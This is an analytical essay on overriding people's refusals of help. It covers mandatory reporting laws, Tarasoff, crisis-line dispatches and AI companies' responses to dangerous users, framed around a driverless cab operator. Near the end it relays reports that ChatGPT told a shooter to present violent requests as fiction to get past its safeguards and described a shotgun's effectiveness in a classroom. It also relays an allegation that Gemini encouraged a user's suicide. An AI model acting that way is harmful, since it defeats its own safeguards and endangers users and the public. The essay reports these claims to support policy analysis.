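The operator could also ask the passenger beforehand for permission to override a later refusal. Such advance consent is called a Ulysses agreement, after a story in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

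In psychiatry, a person with bipolar disorder who has lost jobs and savings to past episodes of mania may ask, while well, to be admitted to hospital when the next one starts, even if she refuses by then. The Netherlands and Washington State give such agreements legal force. In Washington, a patient who has lost capacity can revoke her directive only if she chose to keep that power when she made it. When Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed the survey comments of 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder, 82% supported such agreements, mostly because they knew how badly illness distorted their thinking.

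The main objection is that the person's later wishes also count. According to the encyclopedia's entry on capacity, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still care about things even though they can no longer make their own medical decisions. In her view, what they value now should usually count for more than a directive they wrote years earlier. Mill raised a related problem. He thought a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, because it uses a person's freedom to give up all his future freedom. A Ulysses agreement is easier to defend because it lasts a short time and is meant to restore the person's ability to choose.

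In a cab, advance consent would matter most when the man is talking but nobody can tell how clearly he is thinking. If he once wrote "if I have chest pain and argue about it, call my daughter and then an ambulance", that is a good reason to do so. It also settles whom to call, which is the idea behind ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. Advance consent would add less in other cases. If he has capacity when he objects, he can change his mind, just as McNeilly and colleagues say a capable patient may override his own directive at any time. If he is unconscious, implied consent normally covers the call already.

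Agreeing to a company's terms of service is a very poor substitute for valid medical consent, which requires that the patient has capacity, receives the relevant information, understands it and chooses voluntarily. Almost nobody reads the terms, so passengers don't understand what they are agreeing to. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, 98% didn't notice that the terms demanded their first-born child as payment. The choice is also hardly voluntary if refusing means having no ride home. An operator that wants consent it can rely on should ask a separate, specific question, such as whether to call an ambulance if the passenger has chest pain but refuses one at the time. It should offer the ride whatever the answer, and ask again every year or so.

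### Do people judge a machine more harshly?

Even a justified override may anger people more when a machine carries it out. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), tested this with a story set in 2035. A patient refuses medication, and a doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse, a human or a robot depending on the version, has information suggesting the drug isn't absolutely necessary, and either forces it on the patient or disobeys the doctor. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 7.

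| Participants | What else the researchers varied | How much lower the robot scored than the human for forcing the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo, Finland | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| 268 library visitors in Helsinki | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
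| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 |

In every experiment, participants rated the robot lower than the human nurse when the nurse forced the drug, but generally rated the two about equally when the nurse respected the refusal. Overall, they preferred nurses who respected the refusal, except that they liked incompetent human nurses better when those nurses followed orders. In the Helsinki experiment, they judged every decision more harshly if the patient had died, even though they weren't told that the nurse had caused the death. An operator that honours a refusal should expect some blame if the passenger dies, even if an ambulance wouldn't have saved him.

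The story made overriding the patient harder to justify, because the nurse had reason to think the drug unnecessary and the override involved physical force. Calling an ambulance for a possible heart attack is milder and more urgent, and people might well forgive a cab for it. A survey also cannot settle what the cab ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, warn AI designers against inferring what is right from what people happen to believe or do. Ratings of this kind are better evidence of how passengers will react to an override.

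Interviews from the same project suggest how to make an override more acceptable. An anthropologist read 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 80 on average, the story of the robot forcing the drug on the patient. Most disliked it, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. But many said a human could at least explain the decision or check it with the doctor, while nobody could negotiate with the robot. A driverless cab has a remote assistant who can talk with the passenger. If someone is going to call an ambulance for the man with chest pain against his wishes, the assistant should tell him so, give the reason, and stay on the line while he argues.

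## Do laws that compel reporting protect the people they are meant for?

A remote assistant who fails to persuade the man with chest pain can accept his refusal. But a teacher in the United States who sees suspicious bruises on a pupil must by law tell the authorities, even if the child begs her not to. States have had these mandated reporting laws since the 1960s, so researchers have had time to study what happens when helpers must report regardless of what the person wants.

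### How compulsory reporting works

Every American state requires professionals who work with children, such as teachers, doctors and police officers, to report suspected abuse or neglect. A dozen states also require it of people who process photographs. By 2015, 18 states and Puerto Rico required every adult to report. Texas is one of them, so a remote assistant who sees a father beating his son in a cab in Austin may well have to report it. It is less clear whether the duty applies to an assistant watching from another state or country.

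American law usually requires a report on "reasonable suspicion" rather than proof, and doctors disagree about what that means. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared American pediatricians with German ones, who have no duty to report. They concluded that inconsistencies in each doctor's judgement influenced reporting more than the law did.

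In most states, knowingly failing to report is a misdemeanor. California's usual maximum is six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Someone who reports in good faith but turns out to be wrong is generally immune from lawsuits. A teacher in doubt therefore risks much less by calling than by staying silent. A cab operator deciding whether to call an ambulance has similar incentives.

### From four million referrals to half a million victims

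A call to a child-protection agency is a referral. Staff screen out referrals that don't seem to need a response and look into the rest. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) gives the latest federal figures, for the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies received 4.365 million referrals, screened in 47.1% of them (2,058,720 reports), and found 532,228 children to be victims. CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives a lower total of 4,087,496 referrals, probably because some states don't supply figures for the ones they screen out, but its counts of screened-in reports and victims are the same.

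Agencies therefore identify about one victim for every eight referrals. One referral can name several children, so the chance that any given child is found to be a victim is lower still. Some of the other referrals involve real abuse that can't be proved. According to *Educating early childhood care and education providers*, a paper on a trial of training for childcare staff, most cases of abuse are never disclosed, reported or investigated, or lack enough evidence to confirm.

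Professionals made over 70% of the referrals that agencies screened in during 2023, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*. Neglect accounts for about 65% of cases in CWLA's breakdown and physical abuse for about 16%. The number of victims has fallen by 14% since 2020. The counts alone don't show whether fewer parents are hurting their children or agencies are finding fewer of those who do.

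### When everyone must report

If compulsory reporting finds hidden abuse, states that require everyone to report should find more of it. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017) tested this in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, using records of 204,414 children reported in 2013 for physical abuse alone. The records came from 43 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Fifteen of these places required everyone to report, and the other 30 required only certain professionals to.

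Places with universal reporting laws did not differ significantly from other places in how many children people reported, or in how many victims agencies confirmed, relative to the number of children living there. Relatives, neighbours and other lay people made 20% of the reports under universal laws and 14% elsewhere, but their reports were less likely to be confirmed under those laws. After adjusting for the child's age and the family's known problems, Ho and colleagues estimated that a lay person's report had a 1 in 8 chance of confirmation where reporting was voluntary and less than a 1 in 15 chance where the law required it.

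States that require everyone to report suspected child abuse don't seem to have found more abused children, a gain that might have justified their extra wasted investigations. Some professionals may also report less under these laws. Mental health staff made about 5% of the reports in these states and 8% elsewhere, and Ho and colleagues suggest that some professionals assume somebody else will call.

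The comparison covers only one year, so it can't show what the laws caused. Agencies also confirm abuse by very different standards. New Hampshire and Utah both require everyone to report, yet New Hampshire confirmed under 2% of its reports and Utah about 25%. South Carolina, which has no such requirement, confirmed 54%. This variation could easily hide a real benefit. Still, Child Trends reached a similar conclusion about neglect using 2019 data, finding that reporting policies overall did not promote accurate detection.

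A cab company that told its staff to call 911 at the first suspicion of an emergency would probably get the same result, with many more calls and perhaps no more rescues. Ho and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise abuse, and a company could likewise teach its staff what a stroke looks like on camera.

### Survivors who stopped asking for help

Unlike most small children, an adult with a violent partner decides whether to seek help. Most states require health workers to report injuries from partner violence. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019) note in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* that only four of those states let the patient refuse the report. They analysed a survey of 2,462 adult survivors who were waiting to chat with an advocate at the National Domestic Violence Hotline in spring 2015.

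| What survivors reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They had not asked someone for help because they feared a report | 35% of all survivors |
| A helper had warned them about having to report | 15% of all survivors |
| The warning changed what they told the helper | 61% of those with a warning |
| A helper had actually reported what they said | 8% of all survivors |
| The report made things "much worse" | 51% of about 190 people |
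| The report made things "much better" | 2% of the same people |

About 17% of the survivors whose helpers made a report said it improved matters at all. Many survivors said their partner became more violent after the police came. One said the authorities took the children away and charged the survivor with allowing domestic violence to happen.

The warnings also caused harm. Many survivors responded by withholding or misrepresenting what had happened, and others stopped seeking help from the person who warned them or from anyone. Only 2.5% used the warning as a chance to tell everything and trigger a report. One survivor left out the physical abuse of children, which child-abuse reporting laws are meant to uncover.

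These figures come from people who were still looking for help. Someone rescued by a report years earlier would have little reason to contact a hotline, so the 51% is probably too high for survivors in general. The 35% could be too low, because people too frightened to talk to anyone wouldn't have contacted the hotline either. Laws also can't explain all of the fear, since survivors most often avoided friends and family, who in most states have no duty to report. Cab riders could be just as mistaken about what makes a company call the police, and a single widely shared story like the one from San Mateo might keep some of them quiet.

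Young people seem even more wary. Youth Today's *Domestic Violence Survivors Say Mandatory Reporting Laws Made Their Lives Worse* (2017) puts the figure at 48% for survivors under 18 in the same hotline survey. *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, a study of teenagers after sexual assault, takes its title from a survivor's regret that the hospital had to tell the police. This matters for teenagers with their own Waymo accounts because the company warns them that it may contact a parent. A girl running away from her father needs to be able to name someone else to contact.

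A reporting policy is also hard to evaluate if it deters people from reporting. *When Women Tell* surveyed women in domestic violence shelters about mandatory arrest, a policy under which police must arrest a violent partner. Women who supported the policy were more likely to have told the police about the abuse. The paper warns that such policies may lead women who dislike them to report less, without reducing the violence. Similarly, if riders stopped reporting trouble after an operator adopted a strict policy, the operator could wrongly conclude that its cabs had become safer.

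### Older adults, and support instead of a report

Most states require certain professionals to report suspected abuse of older adults, generally even if the victim objects. Suppose an 80-year-old woman with a clear mind tells her doctor that her son takes her pension and sometimes shoves her. She wants to keep living with him. The doctor may have to report it anyway, but the woman can usually refuse any help a social worker offers, because she has the capacity to make her own decisions.

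This compromise is much like sending an ambulance to the man with chest pain and letting him turn the crew away. But an unwanted visit could harm the mother much more than him, because her son may learn that she talked, and she still has to live with her son after the social worker leaves. So the right to refuse help protects a person well only when the visit itself does little harm.

Some states have tried to reduce unnecessary reports. Since 2023, California has excluded a parent's poverty from its definition of general neglect. New York runs a phone line, separate from its child-abuse hotline, that connects families with food, housing and childcare. A teacher whose pupil comes to school hungry can suggest that the mother call the line, which is likely to do more good than an investigation. Child Trends suggests training professionals to recognise when other support would be appropriate.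 It is too early to say whether these changes leave children safer, and an agency that receives fewer reports could miss a child in real danger.

A cab company could do something similar. If a passenger with a black eye says she is going to her sister's house, the assistant could offer her a domestic violence hotline number and let the cab take her to the house.

### The therapist who did call the police

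Therapists face a similar problem when a patient threatens somebody else. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, a young woman who had rejected him. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was in Brazil, or her family. According to *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014), Poddar broke off contact with his therapist and murdered Tarasoff two months later, after she had come back.

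Her parents sued. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to warn people whom their patients endanger. The court reheard the case and in 1976 changed this to a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which can mean warning her, telling the police or taking other steps. According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), state law has been clear since 2013 that therapists don't have to give a warning. A therapist who gives one gets immunity, but if a warning might make the patient more dangerous, the therapist can protect the victim in another way.

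The psychologist had reported the danger, but the report did not save Tarasoff. A report helps only if the person who receives it knows what to do. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey from the late 1990s in which only 3% of police officers in Michigan and North Carolina had heard of the Tarasoff ruling, although 45% of their stations had received at least one warning from a mental health professional.

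Other states have followed California to different degrees. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), which proposes extending the duty to AI companies, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit but do not require them to break confidentiality, and four that recognise no duty. *Volk v. DeMeerleer Study* (Kuszler and Price, 2018), which includes the District of Columbia, counts 34, nine and eight in the same categories. The laws changed somewhat between the two counts, but reviewers have also long disagreed about how to classify states where a court has only hinted that it would follow California.

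A separate New York law, the SAFE Act of 2013, requires mental health providers to report people likely to cause harm. These reports put about 75,000 people in a database, according to MDedge. Very few of them can have been about to kill anyone.

### Did the duty to warn cost lives?

Critics of the *Tarasoff* ruling predicted that patients would stop telling therapists about violent thoughts, and that therapists would avoid dangerous patients. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, found that laws requiring therapists to warn of violent threats raised homicides by 5%, or 0.4 per 100,000 people a year.

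*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), an earlier version of the analysis, compares homicide rates within each state before and after the state adopted a duty to warn. It uses data from 1981 to 2003 and allows for national trends and for differences such as unemployment and police spending. The estimated effect was larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, as expected if the laws mainly affect patients with a particular victim in mind. The laws had almost no apparent effect on car theft, robbery or manslaughter, which suggests that the homicide result doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime. Laws that permitted a warning without requiring one had no clear effect on homicide.

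There are several reasons to doubt the 5%.

- **It is very large.** Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by about half to raise the total by 5%. People whom the law scared away from treatment would add to the group, but that is still a lot of killings for a rule about confidentiality.
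- **Therapists often don't know the law.** Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's duty. It would be odd if murder rates responded to a distinction that most therapists get wrong.
- **The timing is awkward.** Many states adopted their laws in the late 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up murders in some places much more than in others. Edwards had only rough measures of drug use to adjust for this.
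- **The classification is debatable.** Edwards counted Alabama and Georgia as having a duty because their courts had indicated that they would recognise one, whereas other reviewers classed them as having no rule. Edwards did check such states separately and found no significant difference.

Edwards also had no data on whether patients were hiding their thoughts or therapists were turning them away. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the duty increases homicides. But if warnings were saving many lives, Edwards's method should have had a fair chance of detecting a fall in homicides, and it found none.

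There is better evidence that therapists change their behaviour. In a 2016 case about a patient who had killed his former girlfriend, her son and himself, Washington State's highest court extended therapists' duty to any foreseeable victim, even when the patient has made no threat. Kuszler and Price found that half of the mental health providers they surveyed had already changed their practice, for example by screening out high-risk patients or turning to the police more often. Insurers had not yet seen any claims from the ruling. As Edwards points out about earlier surveys, therapists who dislike a law have a reason to exaggerate its harm. Still, it is easy to believe that some would rather not treat a patient who might get them sued.

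A warning also seems to do less harm when the therapist discusses it with the patient first. In research that Johnson and colleagues cite, therapists who did so said the warning had helped the relationship or made no difference, while those who warned without discussion said it had done harm. These are the therapists' own impressions, and they may have discussed warnings mainly with calmer patients. Still, this is another reason for a remote assistant to tell the man with chest pain about a 911 call before making it.

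### What a rider can hide

A duty to report can uncover hidden harm, but it can also lead people to hide harm they would otherwise have disclosed. Suppose 100 passengers with chest pain would tell a remote assistant about it, and 60 of them would accept an ambulance after a warning. If the company announces that it will always call one, every passenger who still reports the pain will get an ambulance. But if more than 40 keep quiet, fewer than 60 will get one, and those who keep quiet won't hear the warning either. Nobody knows how many would keep quiet, though the 35% in the hotline survey suggests the number could be substantial.

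Cab riders can avoid an unwanted report more easily than most of the people this evidence covers. An abused child can't choose different parents, and a woman with a broken arm needs a hospital. The man with chest pain can say nothing, order a taxi with a human driver, or drive himself home. Driving himself would be the worst result because it would also endanger other people.

On the other hand, the consequences the passenger fears are much milder. A child-abuse report can lead to weeks of investigation and the loss of a child, while a passenger can usually send an ambulance crew away. Giving up driverless cabs also usually means losing only a convenient ride, not treatment, as it does when someone gives up therapy. The evidence from domestic violence therefore applies most directly when a cab company calls the police about something a passenger has confided, and much less when it calls an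 ambulance for a heart attack.

Fear of being reported can stop people from talking about a problem, but this hardly matters when a passenger has collapsed, because the cab's camera can show a seizure without the passenger saying anything. A policy of calling 911 for unresponsive passengers should deter few people from riding, since hardly anyone expects to lose consciousness on the way home. The exception is people who expect to fall asleep. If enough of them wake up to find paramedics at the door, some will stop using driverless cabs after a night out, and a few of those may drive home drunk.

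An operator could measure some of this from its own records. It could compare how many riders take another trip after an ambulance they didn't want with how many do so after a warning alone. (The comparison would need some care, since a few of the first group will still be in hospital.)

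## When do crisis lines and AI companies send help without consent?

A counsellor on a suicide crisis line has much the same problem as a cab company's remote assistant. She is talking or texting with a stranger she can't go to, who may tell her not to send anyone. Crisis lines have handled millions of these conversations and, unlike cab operators, publish some figures on how often they overrule the caller. AI companies now face similar decisions about what people type to chatbots, with far less experience.

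### What the American lifeline requires

Americans in crisis can call, text or chat with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent local centres. GAO counts about 19.1 million contacts between July 2022 and September 2025.

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor must involve them in planning for their own safety and choose the least invasive step that will work. Counsellors send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person still won't or can't protect themselves or has already begun an attempt. They must then send help "with or without" consent. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) defines involuntary intervention to include helping people who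 are medically unable to agree, such as a caller who has passed out, as well as those who refuse.

The term "imminent" is hard to apply. Drapeau (2024) explains in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* that the person must want to die, intend to, and be capable of it, and that the counsellor must believe they would probably kill or seriously harm themselves without urgent action. Drapeau, who directs research for the organisation that runs 988, quotes an earlier critic who wrote that talk of imminence "casts a spell of certitude where none exists", and admits that two counsellors may judge the same call differently.

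By this standard, a remote assistant wouldn't have to call an ambulance for the man with chest pain while he was still talking sensibly. He might be having a heart attack, but she couldn't honestly say he would probably die without help. She could say so if he slumped over.

The policy also has safeguards that a cab company could copy cheaply. Counsellors can reach a supervisor at any hour and ideally get approval before each dispatch. Supervisors review every dispatch afterwards, preferably within 72 hours. Centres must also try to confirm that the responders reached the person.

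### How often do counsellors overrule callers?

Drapeau's largest dataset covers nearly two million calls over four years to September 2023. Counsellors sent emergency services in response to 2.0% of them. The caller had agreed in 16,779 cases and had not in 16,402, so counsellors sent help without consent on about one call in 120. In the remaining 5,578 cases, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether the person had consented.

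988 Lifeline tells the public that callers consent to over half of these dispatches. Drapeau's figures support that claim only if the people nobody found are excluded, and even then the share is barely over half. A cab company would rarely have trouble finding a passenger, since it knows where its car is.

The rate also varies a lot from centre to centre. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some centres may get more desperate callers, and they don't all keep records in the same way. But the gap is so large that the decision to send emergency services probably depends partly on who answers the call.

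Relatives and friends also call about someone at risk, as the daughter of the man with chest pain might. The policy tells counsellors to try to reach that person directly. Over six months in 2021, when a third party reported someone at imminent risk, counsellors sent help without consent on 28% of calls and with consent on 16%. They had often been unable to get the person to cooperate, presumably because they had never spoken to the person.

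*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) covers 491 calls from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk of suicide. Counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after each such call for nine months in 2012. In 99 of the calls, the caller had already begun a suicide attempt.

| What happened | All 491 calls | The 99 with an attempt in progress |
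|---|---|---|
| The danger fell enough that the caller didn't need emergency services | 39.1% | 10.1% |
| The caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| The counsellor sent them without agreement | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Something else, such as a friend staying with the caller | 17.5% | 13.1% |

(The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a few calls fall into two rows.)

A good conversation seems to reduce the need to send help without consent. Counsellors did so on 18% of calls when the caller engaged well with them, and on 54% when the caller didn't. Volunteers did so on 43% of their calls and paid staff on 24%, and counsellors who spent more hours a week on the phones did so less often. This doesn't prove that experience prevents unwanted rescues, because someone who has taken an overdose is also harder to talk to, and volunteers may have had more difficult callers.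 The counsellors also reported on their own work, and it's impossible to tell from their forms which dispatches saved a life.

A low rate of dispatch doesn't prove that a line is doing well, either. In an earlier study that Drapeau describes, researchers listened in on 33 calls made during suicide attempts. Counsellors sent emergency services on only six of the calls and took no steps towards a rescue on ten. The lifeline wrote its rules on imminent risk because of findings like these.

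A cab operator can learn from how crisis lines talk to people, but shouldn't talk for as long. A wish to die can fade during a conversation, as it apparently did on many of the calls in the table, but talking won't clear a blocked artery.

Good evidence shows that callers value the line as a whole. Psychiatric News' *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (2025) reports that Gould's team later interviewed 437 callers, and 88% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. But few calls involve an unrequested dispatch, so we can't infer much from this about whether those dispatches help. The possibility of one does seem to frighten people. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of American adults were concerned that 988 would send law enforcement if they used it, and 40% were concerned that they would have to go to hospital.

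### Lines that promise not to call

Some crisis lines promise not to send anyone unless the caller asks. Trans Lifeline, where transgender people support each other by phone, makes exceptions only when there is a credible threat to someone else or when child-abuse laws require a report. According to Palomar College, Call BlackLine also won't call the police or 911 unless the caller specifically asks.

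Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* gives several reasons for not sending help without a caller's consent. Armed police may hurt a person in crisis. A hospital bill can leave a poor caller homeless, and a police visit can reveal to a young person's family that they are transgender. Trans Lifeline also thinks it would hear less from its callers if it did not promise to get their consent first. Many said that without this promise they would not talk even about walking the dog. In its 2015 survey of about 800 transgender people, roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they would feel unsafe calling one in a crisis. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls on all crisis lines to stop intervening without consent.

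The survey makes it plausible that the promise brings in callers who never contact other lines. Trans Lifeline also says that its approach succeeds more often, but it gives no figures, and comparing deaths would be very hard. The rule is hardest to defend when a caller has taken an overdose, keeps talking for a while and then goes silent, because as written it means that nobody calls an ambulance unless she asked for one. The best argument for it is that she chose this line knowing about the promise, when she could have called 988. Few passengers choose a cab company for its policy on ambulances, so a company that never called one without a request couldn't rely on that argument.

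### Tumbler Ridge

Even Trans Lifeline will call the police about a credible threat to another person. In June 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide whether it had found one. Its automated system had flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, about a dozen staff then reviewed posts describing scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told Canada's AI minister that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

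On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother and six people at a local school. Van Dort dates the attack to 12 February, but on the 11th police were already discussing "Tuesday's" shooting, which was on the 10th. Some accounts, including Lior's first article, count nine dead by including the shooter. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives the police count of eight killed and about 25 injured.

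After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, so the ban had not even kept her off ChatGPT. OpenAI told the police about the second account. Banning a user who seems dangerous without telling anyone is a bit like ordering a threatening passenger out of a cab and driving off. It protects the company's service but does very little for anyone the person might attack.

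In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary says that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible. A user may now meet them without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and regular checks on the thresholds in its automated system.

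O'Leary doesn't estimate how many harmless people the police would be sent to under the looser criteria. That number would be a harder test of the criteria than whether they cover an account whose owner has already killed eight people, since it is easy to say in hindsight that one would report it. She writes that OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, but doesn't mention anyone rechecking accounts it had already banned. That would be an obvious and fairly easy step whenever a company lowers its threshold.

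British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, where the victims and their families had already filed dozens of claims. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this. If it is true, the people who read the conversations wanted to act but couldn't, much like Didi's phone staff when a friend called about Zhao. OpenAI wants a Canadian court to hear the families' claims, and it has refused to give the province the chat records.

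The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relays claims about those records from the magazine Mother Jones, which did not describe its sources. According to the magazine, ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and suggested presenting violent requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. If these claims are true, OpenAI would have to answer for what its chatbot said as well as for not calling the police.

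The province's lawsuit claims that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. It might have, but eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police who questioned Tarasoff's killer let him go. There was still a case for a referral, because the police could have spoken to the shooter's family and checked the house for guns, which OpenAI couldn't do.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

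For users who may harm themselves, OpenAI has built something gentler than a call to the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature for adults on 7 May. It works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature starts only if they accept within a week.
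3. Automated monitoring looks for talk of suicide or self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to approach the contact first.
5. Trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If they see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It gives only the general reason and asks the contact to check in, without including any of the conversation.

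This is a careful version of the middle step in a graded response, which is telling a chosen contact. The user hears about the problem before the contact does. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that unless the user gets a warning, nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify the contact. The limited message also gives the contact enough reason to phone without revealing the user's private thoughts.

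A cab company would need a faster version. An hour is too long to wait with a possible heart attack, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service. For the man with chest pain, a remote assistant should phone his daughter rather than email her. She would need to know more than that "a concern" had come up, such as that he has chest pain and is on his way home.

OpenAI also says that users can remove their contact at any time, but doesn't explain what happens if someone does so just after the warning. If the removal takes effect at once, Trusted Contact is not a Ulysses agreement, because the user can withdraw consent during the crisis. That may be the right choice for a message to a friend, but the feature will then mostly help people who had somebody to name and are at least partly willing to be helped.

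### Should AI companies have a duty to protect?

OpenAI offers Trusted Contact voluntarily, and users choose whether to use it. Lior (2026), a law professor, argues in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* that the law should sometimes require AI companies to act, as most American states require of therapists. Lior would require a company to take reasonable steps when it has special knowledge of a serious danger and can do something about it. Lior thinks this duty is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because the companies have weaker duties of confidentiality. Lior proposes starting with a narrow duty that applies only after software has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it.

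The confidentiality argument is the weakest part of the case. A user who tells a chatbot about her violent partner may expect privacy whether or not a statute promises it, and she may say less if she fears a report, as many survivors in the domestic violence hotline survey did.

One of Lior's own examples shows a gap in the proposal. Jonathan Gavalas took his own life in October 2025. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, his father alleges that Gavalas had formed a romantic attachment to Google's chatbot, Gemini, and that it encouraged him to die so that the two could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it, even after he uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying. A flag for sensitive content could mean many things. But the proposed duty begins only after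 human review, so it wouldn't apply if no one at Google had looked at the flags.

Lior recognises that a company required to act on what it knows has a reason to know less, but expects that courts would not excuse wilful blindness. This may be too optimistic, since a company could comply with the narrow duty by employing fewer reviewers. A better rule would also require the company to have someone review the most serious flags within a reasonable time. Carrier law already partly addresses this problem for cabs, because it covers what the operator has reason to know.

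Lior also accepts that predicting violence is hard even for trained therapists, and that the people who review flagged chats aren't clinicians. A therapist sees dozens of patients, while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent stories or say they could kill their boss. Even a small error rate would mean sending police to many innocent people. Tarasoff's killer had also named his victim, whereas users often mention nobody in particular. A company can't warn a victim it can't identify, but it can still tell the police about the user, as OpenAI could have done in 2025.

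Critics in Canada are more worried about surveillance. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a huge scale, and that it is a last resort that works only once harm is imminent. The Centre prefers safer design and risk assessments. Those are worth having, and if Mother Jones is right about the shotgun, better design might have mattered at Tumbler Ridge. But they don't help a reviewer decide what to do about a frightening conversation they are already reading. OpenAI was also scanning chats before anyone proposed a duty to report, so the extra intrusion would come mostly from any additional scanning and from the reports themselves.

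### What the law requires so far

According to Van Dort, OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent and would have broken no American one. The American Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving customers' messages to the government. Providers may do so if they believe in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury, but the act doesn't require it.

Van Dort identifies two stronger duties. Under American law, providers that learn of child sexual exploitation material must report it to a national tipline, and the largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 if they don't. In Europe, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to promptly inform the authorities of suspected crimes that seriously threaten life or safety. It probably doesn't cover a suicidal user, since it concerns crimes, and whether it applies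 to a private chat with an AI is debatable.

Van Dort would extend the tipline model to other serious threats, with independent experts deciding which reports should go to the police. This would spare companies some difficult judgements, and the experts might send police to fewer people who are only writing crime novels. But Van Dort concedes that it might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat wasn't clearly imminent. The child-exploitation law also doesn't require companies to search for abuse, so copying it would leave them with an incentive not to look for other threats.

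Legislators have mostly pursued milder measures. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington have enacted laws this year, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), which describes crisis intervention for users as a common requirement in such legislation. A chatbot can intervene by showing a helpline number rather than reporting the user to the police.

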